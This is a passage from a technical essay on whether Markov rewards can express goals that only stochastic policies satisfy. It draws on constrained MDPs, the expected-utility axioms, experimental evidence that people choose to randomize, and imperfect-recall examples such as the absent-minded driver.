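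In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay or move to the right state, and in the right state it can only stay. Both $r_0$ and the constrained reward $r_1$ are 0 for staying left and 1 for staying right. They differ only for moving from left to right, where $r_0$ is 1 and $r_1$ is −1. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts, and the expected $r_1$ must be at least 0.

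Suppose the agent starts in the left state with probability 0.75, and let $p$ be the probability that it stays there. Then

$$V_0(p)=0.75(1-p)+0.25=1-0.75p,\qquad V_1(p)=-0.75(1-p)+0.25=0.75p-0.5.$$

The constraint requires $p\ge\tfrac23$. Since $V_0$ falls as $p$ rises, the best policy is to stay with probability exactly $\tfrac23$. The quarter of runs that start on the right add 0.25 to the expected $r_1$. Each move reduces $r_1$ by 1, so this 0.25 can offset moves in at most a quarter of all runs, which is a third of those that start on the left.

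The usual way to make this an ordinary problem is to combine the rewards into $r_0+\lambda r_1$, where $\lambda\ge0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty per unit of shortfall on the constraint. The combined reward is $1-\lambda$ for moving and 0 for staying left. The agent therefore always moves if $\lambda<1$, always stays if $\lambda>1$, and is indifferent if $\lambda=1$.

| Probability of staying, $p$ | $V_0$ | $V_1$ (must be at least 0) | Combined return at $\lambda=1$ |
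|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

So a suitable reward exists, the one with multiplier 1. Under this reward, the best policy scores the same as one that violates the constraint and another that earns only half as much $r_0$.

The right probability also depends on where the agent starts. If it starts on the left with probability 0.6 instead of 0.75, it should stay with probability $\tfrac13$. No single policy is best for both starting distributions, whereas an ordinary Markov reward always has a policy that is optimal from every starting state and hence for every starting distribution. The reward with multiplier 1 is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine whether the right probability is $\tfrac13$ or $\tfrac23$.

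Skalse and Abate consider the goal of maximizing one reward while a second meets a threshold. They rank the policies that meet the threshold by the first reward. All other policies rank below these, ordered by how close they come to the threshold. They prove that no Markov reward reproduces this ranking except in degenerate cases, such as when the two rewards already rank all policies alike or when every policy meets the threshold. Some critics object that constrained goals violate the independence axiom, a condition on rational preferences between gambles, but the ties arise whether or not that objection succeeds.

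### The scalarization fallacy

The best policy for the constrained problem is only one of the policies that maximize the combined reward at the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. A deterministic policy is always among them, and a standard learning algorithm can return it. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the constrained problem, an algorithm that does so has failed. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that it is enough to find $\lambda^*$ and give the combined reward to any standard learning algorithm.

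Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays the three moves evenly, but a predictable player would give the opponent a reason to change. Likewise, the solution to the constrained problem is a policy that leaves no reason to change the multiplier. If the agent in the two-state example always moved, it would violate the constraint, and raising the multiplier would penalize it, whereas a fixed reward cannot change in response.

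Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that, for long-run averages, every solution to the constrained problem maximizes the combined reward at the optimal multipliers, but other policies may maximize it too. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the middle, between them. From the middle it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the middle. Choosing each available action with probability one half solves the problem.

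Calvo-Fullana and colleagues combine the rewards by giving the middle place a weight of 1 and each region a multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, the most it can. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every place gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the right one. They call this "a tautology that provides no information about how to find the optimal policy."

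The ties also affect learning. Szepesvári simulates a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent should take the first action as rarely as possible but at least half the time. If $x$ is the probability of the first action, the learner lowers

$$L(x,\lambda)=x+\lambda\big(\tfrac12-x\big)$$

by adjusting $x$, while a second process raises $L$ by adjusting $\lambda$. The slope in $x$ is $1-\lambda$. Whenever $\lambda$ is below 1, $x$ moves toward 0, and whenever $\lambda$ is above 1, it moves toward 1. The solution is $x=\tfrac12$ with $\lambda=1$, but at $\lambda=1$ the slope is zero for every $x$, so nothing in the reward holds $x$ at one half.

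The result depends on which variable adjusts faster. In one simulation, the steps for $\lambda$ shrink in proportion to $1/k$ at update $k$ and those for $x$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the policy adjusts faster. The multiplier converges, but $x$ keeps swinging between 0 and 1, the two deterministic policies. This happens because the multiplier barely changes while the policy adjusts, so the reward is almost fixed and pushes $x$ to 0 or 1.

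With the step sizes exchanged, $x$ settles at one half, because the multiplier now adjusts to each small change in the policy before the policy has moved far. Szepesvári notes that almost all papers that use two speeds for learning in constrained problems choose the arrangement that oscillates. In the simulation, the better arrangement still converges slowly and oscillates along the way, and he lists proving that it works in general as an open problem.

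Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the switching instead of removing it. They keep updating the multipliers while the agent acts and include the current values in its state. Each multiplier rises while the agent is behind on a requirement and falls while it is ahead. In their three-place example, the agent changes from always leaving a region to always staying there as the region's multiplier passes 1. None of these policies meets the requirements alone, but by switching among them the agent spends an average of one third of its time in the region. They prove that, under standard conditions, this procedure meets every requirement in the long run with probability one and comes close to the best achievable return. But the multipliers depend on the past, so the combined reward is no longer a Markov reward on the original states.

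Zahavy and colleagues claim in their title that reward is enough for convex goals. This claim likewise relies on rewards that, during learning, their method recomputes from the occupancies of earlier policies. It also relies on averaging the resulting policies, because the average converges to the goal's optimum even when no single policy does.

### How much randomness constraints require

If a problem has $n$ constraints and some policy satisfies them all, then some optimal memoryless policy randomizes in at most $n$ states. Denardo and colleagues count actions instead and state that the policy needs at most $n$ actions in total beyond one per state, a result they credit to Feinberg and Shwartz. For example, the policy could use two actions in each of $n$ states, or $n+1$ actions in a single state.

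The bound follows from the geometry of the occupancy polytope. Each constraint cuts the polytope with a flat boundary. The return from $r_0$ is linear, so some corner of the remaining region is optimal. A new corner can appear only where the boundaries reduce a face of the original polytope to a single point, and each boundary lowers the dimension by at most one. The optimal corner therefore lies on a face of the original polytope with dimension at most $n$, and the policies on such a face use at most $n$ extra actions.

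The 0/−1 reward for this policy therefore leaves at most $n$ proportions open. The combined reward can leave more open, as in the example with two regions, where it makes every policy equally good. State-action entropy has no comparable limit, because its best policy randomizes in every reachable state with a choice of actions.

Denardo and colleagues also show that an agent can randomize just once, by drawing one of at most $n+1$ deterministic policies at the start and following it from then on. In Szepesvári's example, it would draw "always stay" with probability $\tfrac23$ and "always move" with probability $\tfrac13$. But the two policies are still equally good under the reward, so the reward doesn't determine these probabilities.

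A designer could avoid the issue by accepting only deterministic policies. Szepesvári mentions a practical reason to do so: random decisions are hard to reproduce or explain to the people they affect. But this restriction can greatly reduce the return. In the two-state example, suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.51. Staying with a probability of about 4% satisfies the constraint and earns 0.98. The only deterministic policy that satisfies it is to always stay, which earns 0.49, the lowest return any policy can get.

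The problem also becomes harder to compute. With randomization allowed and constraints on expected totals, the flow constraints and the thresholds form a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. For deterministic policies, as McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recounts, the problem is NP-hard with only one constraint. With two constraints, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that satisfies them. (No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems efficiently in every case.)

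Szepesvári's proof for two constraints uses the problem of finding a route through a network that visits each of its $N$ points once and ends where it began. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it leaves the starting point, and the two constraints together force its return to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. A deterministic policy achieves that return only if it comes back to the start every $N$ steps, which means it has found such a route. A stochastic policy can achieve the same return by mixing shorter loops with paths that never come back to the start. McMahan gives an efficient approximation for deterministic policies, but the resulting policies may slightly exceed the constraint limits.

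### How easily the ties break

Even when a reward weakly expresses a stochastic optimum, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make that policy suboptimal. If the two branches of the fork have equal rewards, every policy is optimal. Adding a bonus $\varepsilon$ to each step in the left state makes the return a constant plus $0.9\,\varepsilon q$. For any positive $\varepsilon$, however small, the only optimal policy is then to always go left, and the state entropy falls from 0.949 nats under the even split to 0.325. If the bonus is in the right state instead, the only optimal policy is to always go right, with the same entropy of 0.325 nats.

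A deterministic policy that is strictly better than the alternatives stays optimal despite small errors in the reward. If the left state gives a reward of 1 and the right state gives 0, a designer can get each number wrong by anything less than 0.5, and always going left remains the only optimal policy. But the even split is optimal only if the two branches have exactly the same value, so if the designer estimates the rewards from data, small errors will almost always break the tie.

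In defense of the reply, small errors lose little reward. With a bonus of $\varepsilon$ on the left, the even split earns only $0.45\,\varepsilon$ less than the optimum, so it remains nearly optimal. But every policy on the fork is within $0.9\,\varepsilon$ of the optimum, so a learner that stops at any nearly optimal policy could stop anywhere, and one that continues will end at a deterministic policy.

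In the constrained example, the direction of the error in the multiplier also matters. At a multiplier of 0.99, the only optimal policy is to always move, which makes the expected $r_1$ −0.5 and violates the constraint. At 1.01, the only optimal policy is to always stay, which satisfies the constraint but lowers the expected $r_0$ from 0.5 to 0.25. Even at exactly 1, the result depends on how the learner breaks ties. A learner that takes the first action on its list will not randomize, and one that gets an entropy bonus for randomizing is no longer maximizing the reward alone.

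## The reply that the goal itself breaks an axiom of rational choice

Another reply is that the fault lies with the goals. On this view, no Markov reward expresses them exactly because a goal that only a coin toss can satisfy breaks an axiom of rational choice. The axioms come from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which works out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent.

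### Five axioms and a theorem

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Write $A\succsim B$ if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, $A\succ B$ if it is strictly better, and $A\sim B$ if the two are equally good. The mixture $pA+(1-p)B$ draws a history from $A$ with probability $p$ and from $B$ otherwise. Four of the axioms are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility:

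- Completeness: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A\succsim B$ or $B\succsim A$.
- Transitivity: if $A\succsim B$ and $B\succsim C$, then $A\succsim C$.
- Independence: for any $C$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A\succsim B$ if and only if $pA+(1-p)C\succsim pB+(1-p)C$.
- Continuity: if $A\succsim B\succsim C$, then $pA+(1-p)C\sim B$ for some $p$.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these four axioms if and only if it ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function $u$ over histories. A designer could turn $u$ into a reward by giving the agent the change in $u$ at every step. But that change can depend on the whole history, so the reward need not be Markov.

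The fifth axiom closes the gap. Let $t\cdot A$ be the distribution in which a step $t$ (an observation and an action) comes first and a history from $A$ follows. The axiom requires that each step have a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

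In terms of utility, this means $u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$. Putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them but cannot reverse their order. If $B$ is the empty history, with utility 0, the equation becomes $u(t\cdot A)=u(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(A)$, where $u(t)$ is the reward for the step.

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward $r$, a discount function $\gamma$ and a utility $u$ such that $u$ is 0 for the empty history,

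$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

and the expected value of $u$ ranks all distributions as the preference does. The discount function is the one in the fifth axiom, and the reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. A fixed discount, like the 0.9 on the fork, is the special case where $\gamma(t)$ is the same for every step.

The preference in this theorem doesn't refer to any environment, so the reward must rank every distribution over histories, including those that no policy in a given environment could produce. That requirement is stricter than ranking expression, so a goal can break the axioms and still have a perfect reward in some environments. For example, state entropy has a perfect reward in the environment of Viteri and colleagues, where one action is itself random. To explain why the fork is different, we need a violation that occurs on the fork.

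### How a coin toss breaks independence

Let $L$ and $R$ be the distributions over histories that result from always going left and always going right. The agent makes only one choice, so going left with probability $q$ produces the mixture $qL+(1-q)R$. Suppose that $L\sim R$. If we mix each of them with $L$ at even odds, independence gives

$$L=\tfrac12L+\tfrac12L\;\sim\;\tfrac12R+\tfrac12L.$$

A fair coin toss between the branches is therefore exactly as good as always going left. Under state entropy, always going left and always going right also score the same, but the coin toss scores far higher.

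The conflict doesn't depend on the tie. For the 70/30 target, always going left is better than always going right, so $L\succ R$. Mixing each with $L$, with a weight of 70% on $L$, gives $L\succ0.7L+0.3R$. But the goal ranks these two in the opposite order, because only the mixture matches the target exactly.

Betweenness, a somewhat weaker axiom than independence, also rules out a strict preference for randomizing, as Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) point out in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*. It requires only that a mixture of two options is never better than both or worse than both. Some well-known alternatives to expected utility keep betweenness and drop independence.

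The same reasoning applies beyond the fork. Over any fixed number of steps, an agent could make all its random draws in advance, one for each possible situation, then follow the resulting plan. A stochastic policy is therefore a mixture of deterministic plans. If a goal satisfies independence, the mixture cannot be better than every plan in it, so some deterministic plan is at least as good, though that plan may depend on the history. The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov, and with a Markov reward the agent doesn't need memory either.

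A goal that breaks independence doesn't always require a random policy. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the goal is a high average total with a heavy penalty for variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what came first, which requires memory but no randomness. They trace this to the fifth axiom, but the goal also breaks independence. With a penalty of 4 per unit of variance, a certain total of 1 scores 1 and a certain total of 0 scores 0. Mixing each evenly with a certain 0 reverses the order, because the first mixture scores $0.5-4\times0.25=-0.5$ and the second still scores 0.

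### A constrained goal with four histories

Bowling and colleagues also show that constrained goals break the axioms. Their example has two actions, L and R, and four histories, LL, LR, RL and RR. The goal is to maximize the expected value of a base reward $r_1$ while keeping the expected value of $r_2$ at 0 or above. Any distribution that meets this limit is better than any that doesn't. As printed, the example needs RR to meet the limit in the case against independence and to miss it in the case against continuity. If LL replaces RR as the worst option in the continuity case, one set of payoffs can fit both, for example:

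| History | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 3 | −1 |
| LR | 1 | −1 |
| RL | 2 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal violates independence. An even mixture of RL and RR has an expected $r_1$ of 1 and an expected $r_2$ of 0, so it meets the limit. LL doesn't, so the mixture is better. If the mixture and LL are each mixed evenly with RR, both results meet the limit, but the one containing LL is now better because its expected $r_1$ is 1.5, while the other's is only 0.5.

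For continuity, the best option is again the even mixture of RL and RR, and the worst is LL. The middle option is an even mixture of LR and RR, which has an expected $r_1$ of 0.5. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. But any share of LL, however small, makes the expected $r_2$ negative and the mixture worse than the middle option. With no LL, the mixture is better than the middle option, so no mixture is exactly as good.

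Giving up the axioms does let a designer express more. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) studies goals that set a minimum return for each of several rewards. Such minimums can separate a finite set of good policies from a finite set of bad ones whenever no bad policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the good policies' occupancy measures. On the fork, one reward can be 1 in the left state and another can be 1 in the right state. If the designer requires a return of at least 0.45 from each (scaled by $1-\gamma$), only the even split qualifies.

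### Why someone might want the coin toss

The best-known argument for preferring a coin toss comes from welfare economics. In 1955 John Harsanyi argued that if individuals and society all obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with a case that has the same structure as the fork. In it, society is indifferent between an option that benefits only one person and an option that benefits only another. Independence then implies that a fair lottery between the two is no better than choosing the first person. Diamond thought the lottery was strictly better because it gives the second person a chance.

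Economists distinguish ex ante judgments, made before the uncertainty is resolved, from ex post judgments, made afterwards. Mongin and Pivato (2018) apply this distinction to social choice. The lottery is fair ex ante, but one person still ends up with nothing. The even split on the fork is similar, since its visits are even only on average over many runs.

Mark Machina gave the problem a domestic form in 1989. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Most people recognize this preference, and few would call the mother irrational. (Some retellings give her a favorite child. She then prefers the toss even to the result she likes best, but the tie in Machina's version is enough for the violation.)

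### Evidence that people choose to randomize

Economists have long known that people often give different answers when asked the same question again. This could be a mistake or a change of taste. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations from a deliberate wish to randomize. They had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected round, so that nobody could gain by building a varied portfolio. In one part, they asked the same question three times in a row and told the students in advance that they would.

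Even then, 71% of the students switched answers at least once. Almost all the switching was on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, such as one that offered equal chances of 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens against equal chances of 16, 16, 94 or 94. In another part of the experiment, 29% chose at least once to pay a token, worth five cents, to have the computer toss a coin for them. Indifference can explain switching but not paying for the coin. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had switched said they did it deliberately, often as a form of hedging. A shorter experiment repeated one question with stakes ten times as high, and half the students still switched.

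Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Flipping a Coin*, had 69 students choose twice between two sets of shopping vouchers. The first choice counted with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. An expected-utility maximizer with a strict preference would make the same choice twice, but 28% of the students switched. In a control group that chose only once, 81% picked the more popular set. Among those who chose twice, only 64% picked that set the second time, so the switches were not just random noise around a stable preference.

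In another of their experiments, 94 students could choose either voucher for certain or a 60/40 lottery between them, and 53% chose a lottery. A second group could obtain the same odds by choosing twice, but only 28% randomized. If people cared only about the probabilities of the outcomes, the two groups should have randomized at similar rates. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that people sometimes want to avoid responsibility for a choice, and that an explicit lottery lets them blame chance.

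They also found the pattern in a decision with much higher stakes. Applicants to some German university programs had to submit several rankings of universities, any of which might determine their place. Among 8,508 applicants with no strategic reason to vary their rankings, 14% submitted lists that differed in at least one position. The later version, *Flipping a coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2018), adds a survey of applicants which indicates that the randomness was intentional.

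Such behavior can follow from a stable ranking. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) model a person who considers every mixture of the available options and chooses the best one. They prove that choices fit this model if and only if they satisfy a consistency condition. Suppose that, in a sequence of menus, the mixture chosen from each menu after the first was also available from the menu before it. Then the last menu must not contain any mixture that gives better odds of reaching every amount of money than the mixture chosen from the first. The underlying ranking is complete and transitive, but it need not satisfy independence.

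A designer with a concave goal does the same thing on the occupancy polytope, choosing the mixture of deterministic policies that best meets the goal. The options in the mixture complement each other, so removing one can make another less likely to be chosen. Suppose the mother could also give each child a small candy. She might still toss a coin for the treat, but if she could no longer give it to Benjamin, she might choose the candies instead. Removing Benjamin's option would then lower Abigail's chance of the treat from one half to zero. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a person who randomizes for reasons other than indifference must show this kind of reversal for some set of options, whereas someone who randomizes only because their tastes fluctuate never does.

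It is less clear how often such rankings explain real choices. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicate the switching and find that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explains it. But Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, found in an experiment that preferences favoring mixtures explain only a small share of the mixtures people choose. The experiments also measure how people behave rather than what they want, which is the subject of the theorem. Bowling and colleagues draw this distinction in response to evidence of human irrationality. At most, the experiments show that some people have preferences like the mother's, but that is enough to make the question about designers more than hypothetical.

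### Putting the toss into the outcome

A defender of the axioms can accept the mother's preference by describing her outcomes more fully. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". If the mother assigns a utility of 1 to outcomes that follow a toss and 0 to the others, she prefers the toss and satisfies independence.

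We can make this answer concrete on the fork by adding a third action in the start state, "toss a fair coin", which leads to the left or right state with equal probability. This action has a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. If the agent tosses with probability $c$, its return is $0.1c$. The only optimal policy is to always toss, which is deterministic and reaches the maximum state entropy.

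This policy is also much less fragile than the even split was under equal rewards. If the designer accidentally adds a bonus of $\varepsilon$ to each step in the left state, always going left earns $0.9\,\varepsilon$ and always tossing earns $0.1+0.45\,\varepsilon$, so tossing remains the only optimal policy as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.22.

However, the reward still doesn't express state entropy exactly. Any policy that takes left and right equally often maximizes state entropy, whatever its chance of tossing the coin, but one that never tosses earns no reward. In the triangle of policies with corners at left, right and toss, the policies that maximize state entropy form a line from the toss corner to the middle of the opposite edge. That line is not a face of the triangle, so no Markov reward has exactly these policies as its optima. The new action makes premise 2 of the original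 argument false, since a deterministic policy is now among the best, but the conclusion remains true of state entropy.

The reward may suit a goal of fairness exactly if what matters is that a visible toss takes place, but the toss must be an event in the history. When the policy itself randomizes, the history records only that the agent went left, not that it could have gone right. A reward that depended on the policy's probabilities would no longer be Markov. Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to depend on what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes, but the designer must still have something to observe.

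The same device works in any finite environment. For any stochastic policy $\pi$, we can add one action to each state that has the same effect as choosing an action with $\pi$'s probabilities. If these new actions earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the only optimal behavior is to take the new action in every state the agent reaches. But the designer must first build $\pi$ into the environment. For the 70/30 target, that means supplying a coin that lands left 70% of the time. The reward makes using the coin optimal, but the odds, which no reward could specify, come from the coin.

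So the device changes the problem, and the claim still holds for the original fork. The fuller description must also match what the designer values. Someone who wants both branches visited equally often has no reason to care whether a coin or the agent's own policy produced the balance. If we could add any detail to the description of an outcome, no preference would violate independence.

### Must a designer's goal obey the axioms?

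In Machina's story, Abigail wins the coin toss. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat. If she agreed each time, she would never hand over the treat, and if she were willing to pay a little for each toss, she would eventually run out of money. Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) argues that money pumps can defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including independence.

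The mother can answer that Benjamin has had his chance. Machina argues more generally, as *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarizes him, that a person's later preferences should take into account the risks already borne. If hers do, she has no reason to toss again, and no one can exploit her. According to Machina, arguments like Benjamin's rely on the assumption that only what can still happen matters. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes him as calling this assumption a version of "the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject".

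Bowling and colleagues think this assumption, which they call sequential consistency, is harder to reject than independence. If one continuation of a history is better than another when the history is certain, it must also be better when the history is one of several possibilities. The mother's preference breaks this rule. If the first coin was certain to favor Abigail, a second toss would be better than giving her the treat, because it gives Benjamin an even chance. If the first coin was fair, a second toss after a win for Abigail would be worse, because it would lower her overall chance to a quarter. Constrained goals also break the rule. In Szepesvári's example, the best behavior on the left depends on how often the agent might have started on the right.

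*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that being rational about means to ends doesn't require independence, because a person's attitudes to uncertain prospects may be part of what they ultimately value. If the mother values giving both children a chance for its own sake, no one can show from the outcomes alone that she has failed by her own standards.

A designer's position also differs from the mother's because the designer usually chooses a policy once, before anything happens. An agent following a fixed policy of tossing a coin at the fork doesn't accept offers to toss again. The money-pump argument has more force against an agent that replans. If such an agent applied the entropy goal only to its own future, it would want another toss whenever it could still leave a branch. To stick to the plan, it would have to keep taking into account the runs that went the other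 way.

Some designers have ordinary reasons to count those other runs. For example, a taxi company may have to keep its average emissions below a legal limit. How much one trip may emit then depends on the other trips, and a preference about single trips that depends on other trips violates sequential consistency. A defender of the axioms can reply that the company's real outcome is the whole collection of trips, and that its preferences about collections may satisfy every axiom. But if the company trains its cars with a reward that depends only on the current trip, that reward still cannot express the limit.

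## The reply that randomness replaces missing memory, information or coordination

An agent can need to randomize even when its goal is an ordinary Markov reward. If it forgets what it has done, cannot see the whole state or cannot coordinate with others, randomizing can partly compensate. According to this reply, a stochastic optimum may come from a limit on the agent rather than a limit on what rewards can express. Conversely, an agent with enough memory or information can often meet a nonlinear goal without randomizing.

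### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver planning a trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0, the second leads home and is worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel and is worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and the driver knows in advance that, on reaching either one, they won't remember whether they have already passed another.

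The driver's rule must therefore be the same at both intersections, so it amounts to one number $p$, the probability of continuing. The driver gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$, for an expected payoff of

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection earns 1.25, and the best rule, continuing with probability $p=\tfrac23$, earns $\tfrac43$.

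These payoffs are a Markov reward, since each depends only on the intersection and the action taken there. Yet the only optimal rule is stochastic. The theorem that some deterministic policy is optimal doesn't apply, because it assumes that the agent sees the state. A driver who could tell the intersections apart would continue at the first, exit at the second and earn 4.

The rule gives the three outcomes (first exit, home and motel) the probabilities $1-p$, $p(1-p)$ and $p^2$. A driver who could see the state could reach any three probabilities that add up to 1, which form a triangle with one outcome at each corner. The absent-minded driver can reach only a curve from the first-exit corner to the motel corner that bends toward home. A linear function on the triangle is always highest at some corner, but on the curve it can be highest between the ends.

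Tossing a coin once, in the bar, doesn't help because it produces only the points on the straight line between the two ends of the curve, and on that line the driver never gets home. But in a fully observed environment, one draw at the start can always replace repeated randomizing.

Randomizing helps with only some kinds of forgetting. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, in a finite decision problem, randomizing can beat every deterministic rule only if the agent may face the same decision twice in one run without being able to tell the two occasions apart. They call this condition absentmindedness and trace the result to Isbell. A driver who hears a traffic report and later forgets it, but meets each decision at most once, cannot do better by randomizing. The driver could draw an action for every decision in advance, which amounts to picking a deterministic rule at random, and the average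 payoff over such rules cannot exceed the payoff of the best one. Conversely, in any problem with absentmindedness, some choice of payoffs makes randomizing strictly better than every deterministic rule.

In Isbell's interpretation, the agent is an organization rather than a person with a bad memory. Its members share the same interests, act at different times and follow one simple instruction. They could do better if they had separate instructions or told each other what they had done. If neither is possible, an instruction to randomize lets them act differently from one another.

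Piccione and Rubinstein present the example as a paradox, because the driver seems to have a reason to change the plan on the road. Under the plan, the driver reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so a driver at an intersection is at the first with probability 0.6. If the driver chooses $p$ afresh for this intersection and any later one, the best choice is $\tfrac13$ rather than $\tfrac23$. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent.

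One way to remove the conflict is to let the driver choose only the present action and keep to the plan at the other intersection. Continuing past the first intersection is then worth $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times4=2$. Overall, continuing is worth $0.6\times2+0.4\times1=1.6$ and exiting is worth $0.6\times0+0.4\times4=1.6$, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. But the two actions tie, just as the actions in the support of a stochastic optimum do when the agent sees the state, and it is the comparison of whole rules in the bar that singles out $\tfrac23$.

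### A hidden state

A forgetful agent loses more when the task never ends. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan construct an environment with two states that look identical to the agent. Action A gives a reward of $R$ in the first state and $-R$ in the second, and action B does the reverse. The agent moves to the other state when it gains $R$ and stays where it is when it loses $R$. The table gives total discounted returns for $R=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9.

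| Policy | Start in the state where A pays | Start in the state where A loses |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | −8 | −10 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, beginning with A | 10 | 8 |
| See the state and take the paying action | 10 | 10 |

An agent that always takes the same action soon gets stuck in the state where that action loses. Choosing by coin flip frees it about half the time. Singh and colleagues point out that the coin's advantage grows without limit as $R$ increases, provided the discount is above one half. But an agent that remembers its last action can do far better than the coin by alternating, without any randomness. As with the driver, the premise that the policy can depend on the state fails, because the agent doesn't see the state.

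If both starting states are equally likely and the agent takes A with probability $p$, its return (multiplied by $1-\gamma$, as before) is

$$J(p)=-\gamma R\,(2p-1)^2.$$

Whenever $p$ differs from one half, the agent spends more time in the state where its favored action loses, and the loss grows with the square of the difference. The squared distance from a 50/50 target on the fork gave a parabola of the same shape, because that goal was nonlinear in occupancy. In this case the goal is an ordinary sum of rewards, and the curve comes from the agent's inability to see the state. The relationship between the score and $p$ is therefore not enough to tell which of the two produced it.

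Singh and colleagues recommend searching among stochastic memoryless policies because estimating a hidden state can take a lot of data and computation. But according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Littman showed that finding the best memoryless policy under hidden states is NP-hard.

### An opponent who adapts

The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same whatever policy the agent adopts. That holds in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with a fixed probability, but it fails if the opponent can learn the agent's policy and respond to it.

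Suppose the opponent always finds the best reply. A player who always chooses the same move then loses every round, and only choosing each move with equal probability guarantees an average of 0. Against each fixed opponent, the average reward is still linear in the player's probabilities. But the guaranteed average is the lowest of three linear functions, one for each reply, and the lowest of several linear functions can reach its maximum where every move has a positive probability.

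The presence of another player doesn't by itself make randomizing necessary. If the opponent always plays whatever would have beaten the agent's last move, the agent can treat its last move as the state. After playing rock, it expects paper and plays scissors. It then expects rock and plays paper, and so on, winning every round after the first. The theorem applies again because the opponent's rule is fixed and the state includes everything the rule depends on.

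Randomizing against an opponent also involves ties, because a player has no reason to stick to fixed odds unless the moves are equally good. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) examines this problem for players who must randomize to punish one another. In the standard construction, the punisher later receives compensation that depends on the action played, which makes all the actions equally good overall. The compensation has to fit the discount factor exactly, and the paper shows that this fine-tuning is unavoidable. It also finds that randomizing becomes more important as the players get worse information about each other's actions.

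None of these cases contradicts the argument against Markov rewards, because its first premise is about a fully observed environment. But they show that a stochastic optimal policy counts as evidence only after someone has checked that the agent sees the state and that the environment doesn't respond to the agent's policy.

### A fixed sequence in place of a coin

Memory can also replace randomness when the goal is nonlinear. Suppose an agent has a single state, chooses left or right at every step forever, and should divide its discounted time evenly between left and right. A policy that takes one fixed action in each state fails completely. A memoryless policy that flips a coin at each step succeeds, but so does a fixed sequence of actions, which the agent can follow if it has memory.

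With a discount of 0.9, plain alternation doesn't split the weight evenly. Earlier steps count for more, so the first action gets $1/(1+\gamma)$ of the weight, or 52.6%. Taking whichever action has had less weight so far works better. The sequence then begins left, right, right, left, right, left, left, right. After these eight steps, left has 28.5% of the total weight and right has 28.4%, and in the limit the split is exactly even.

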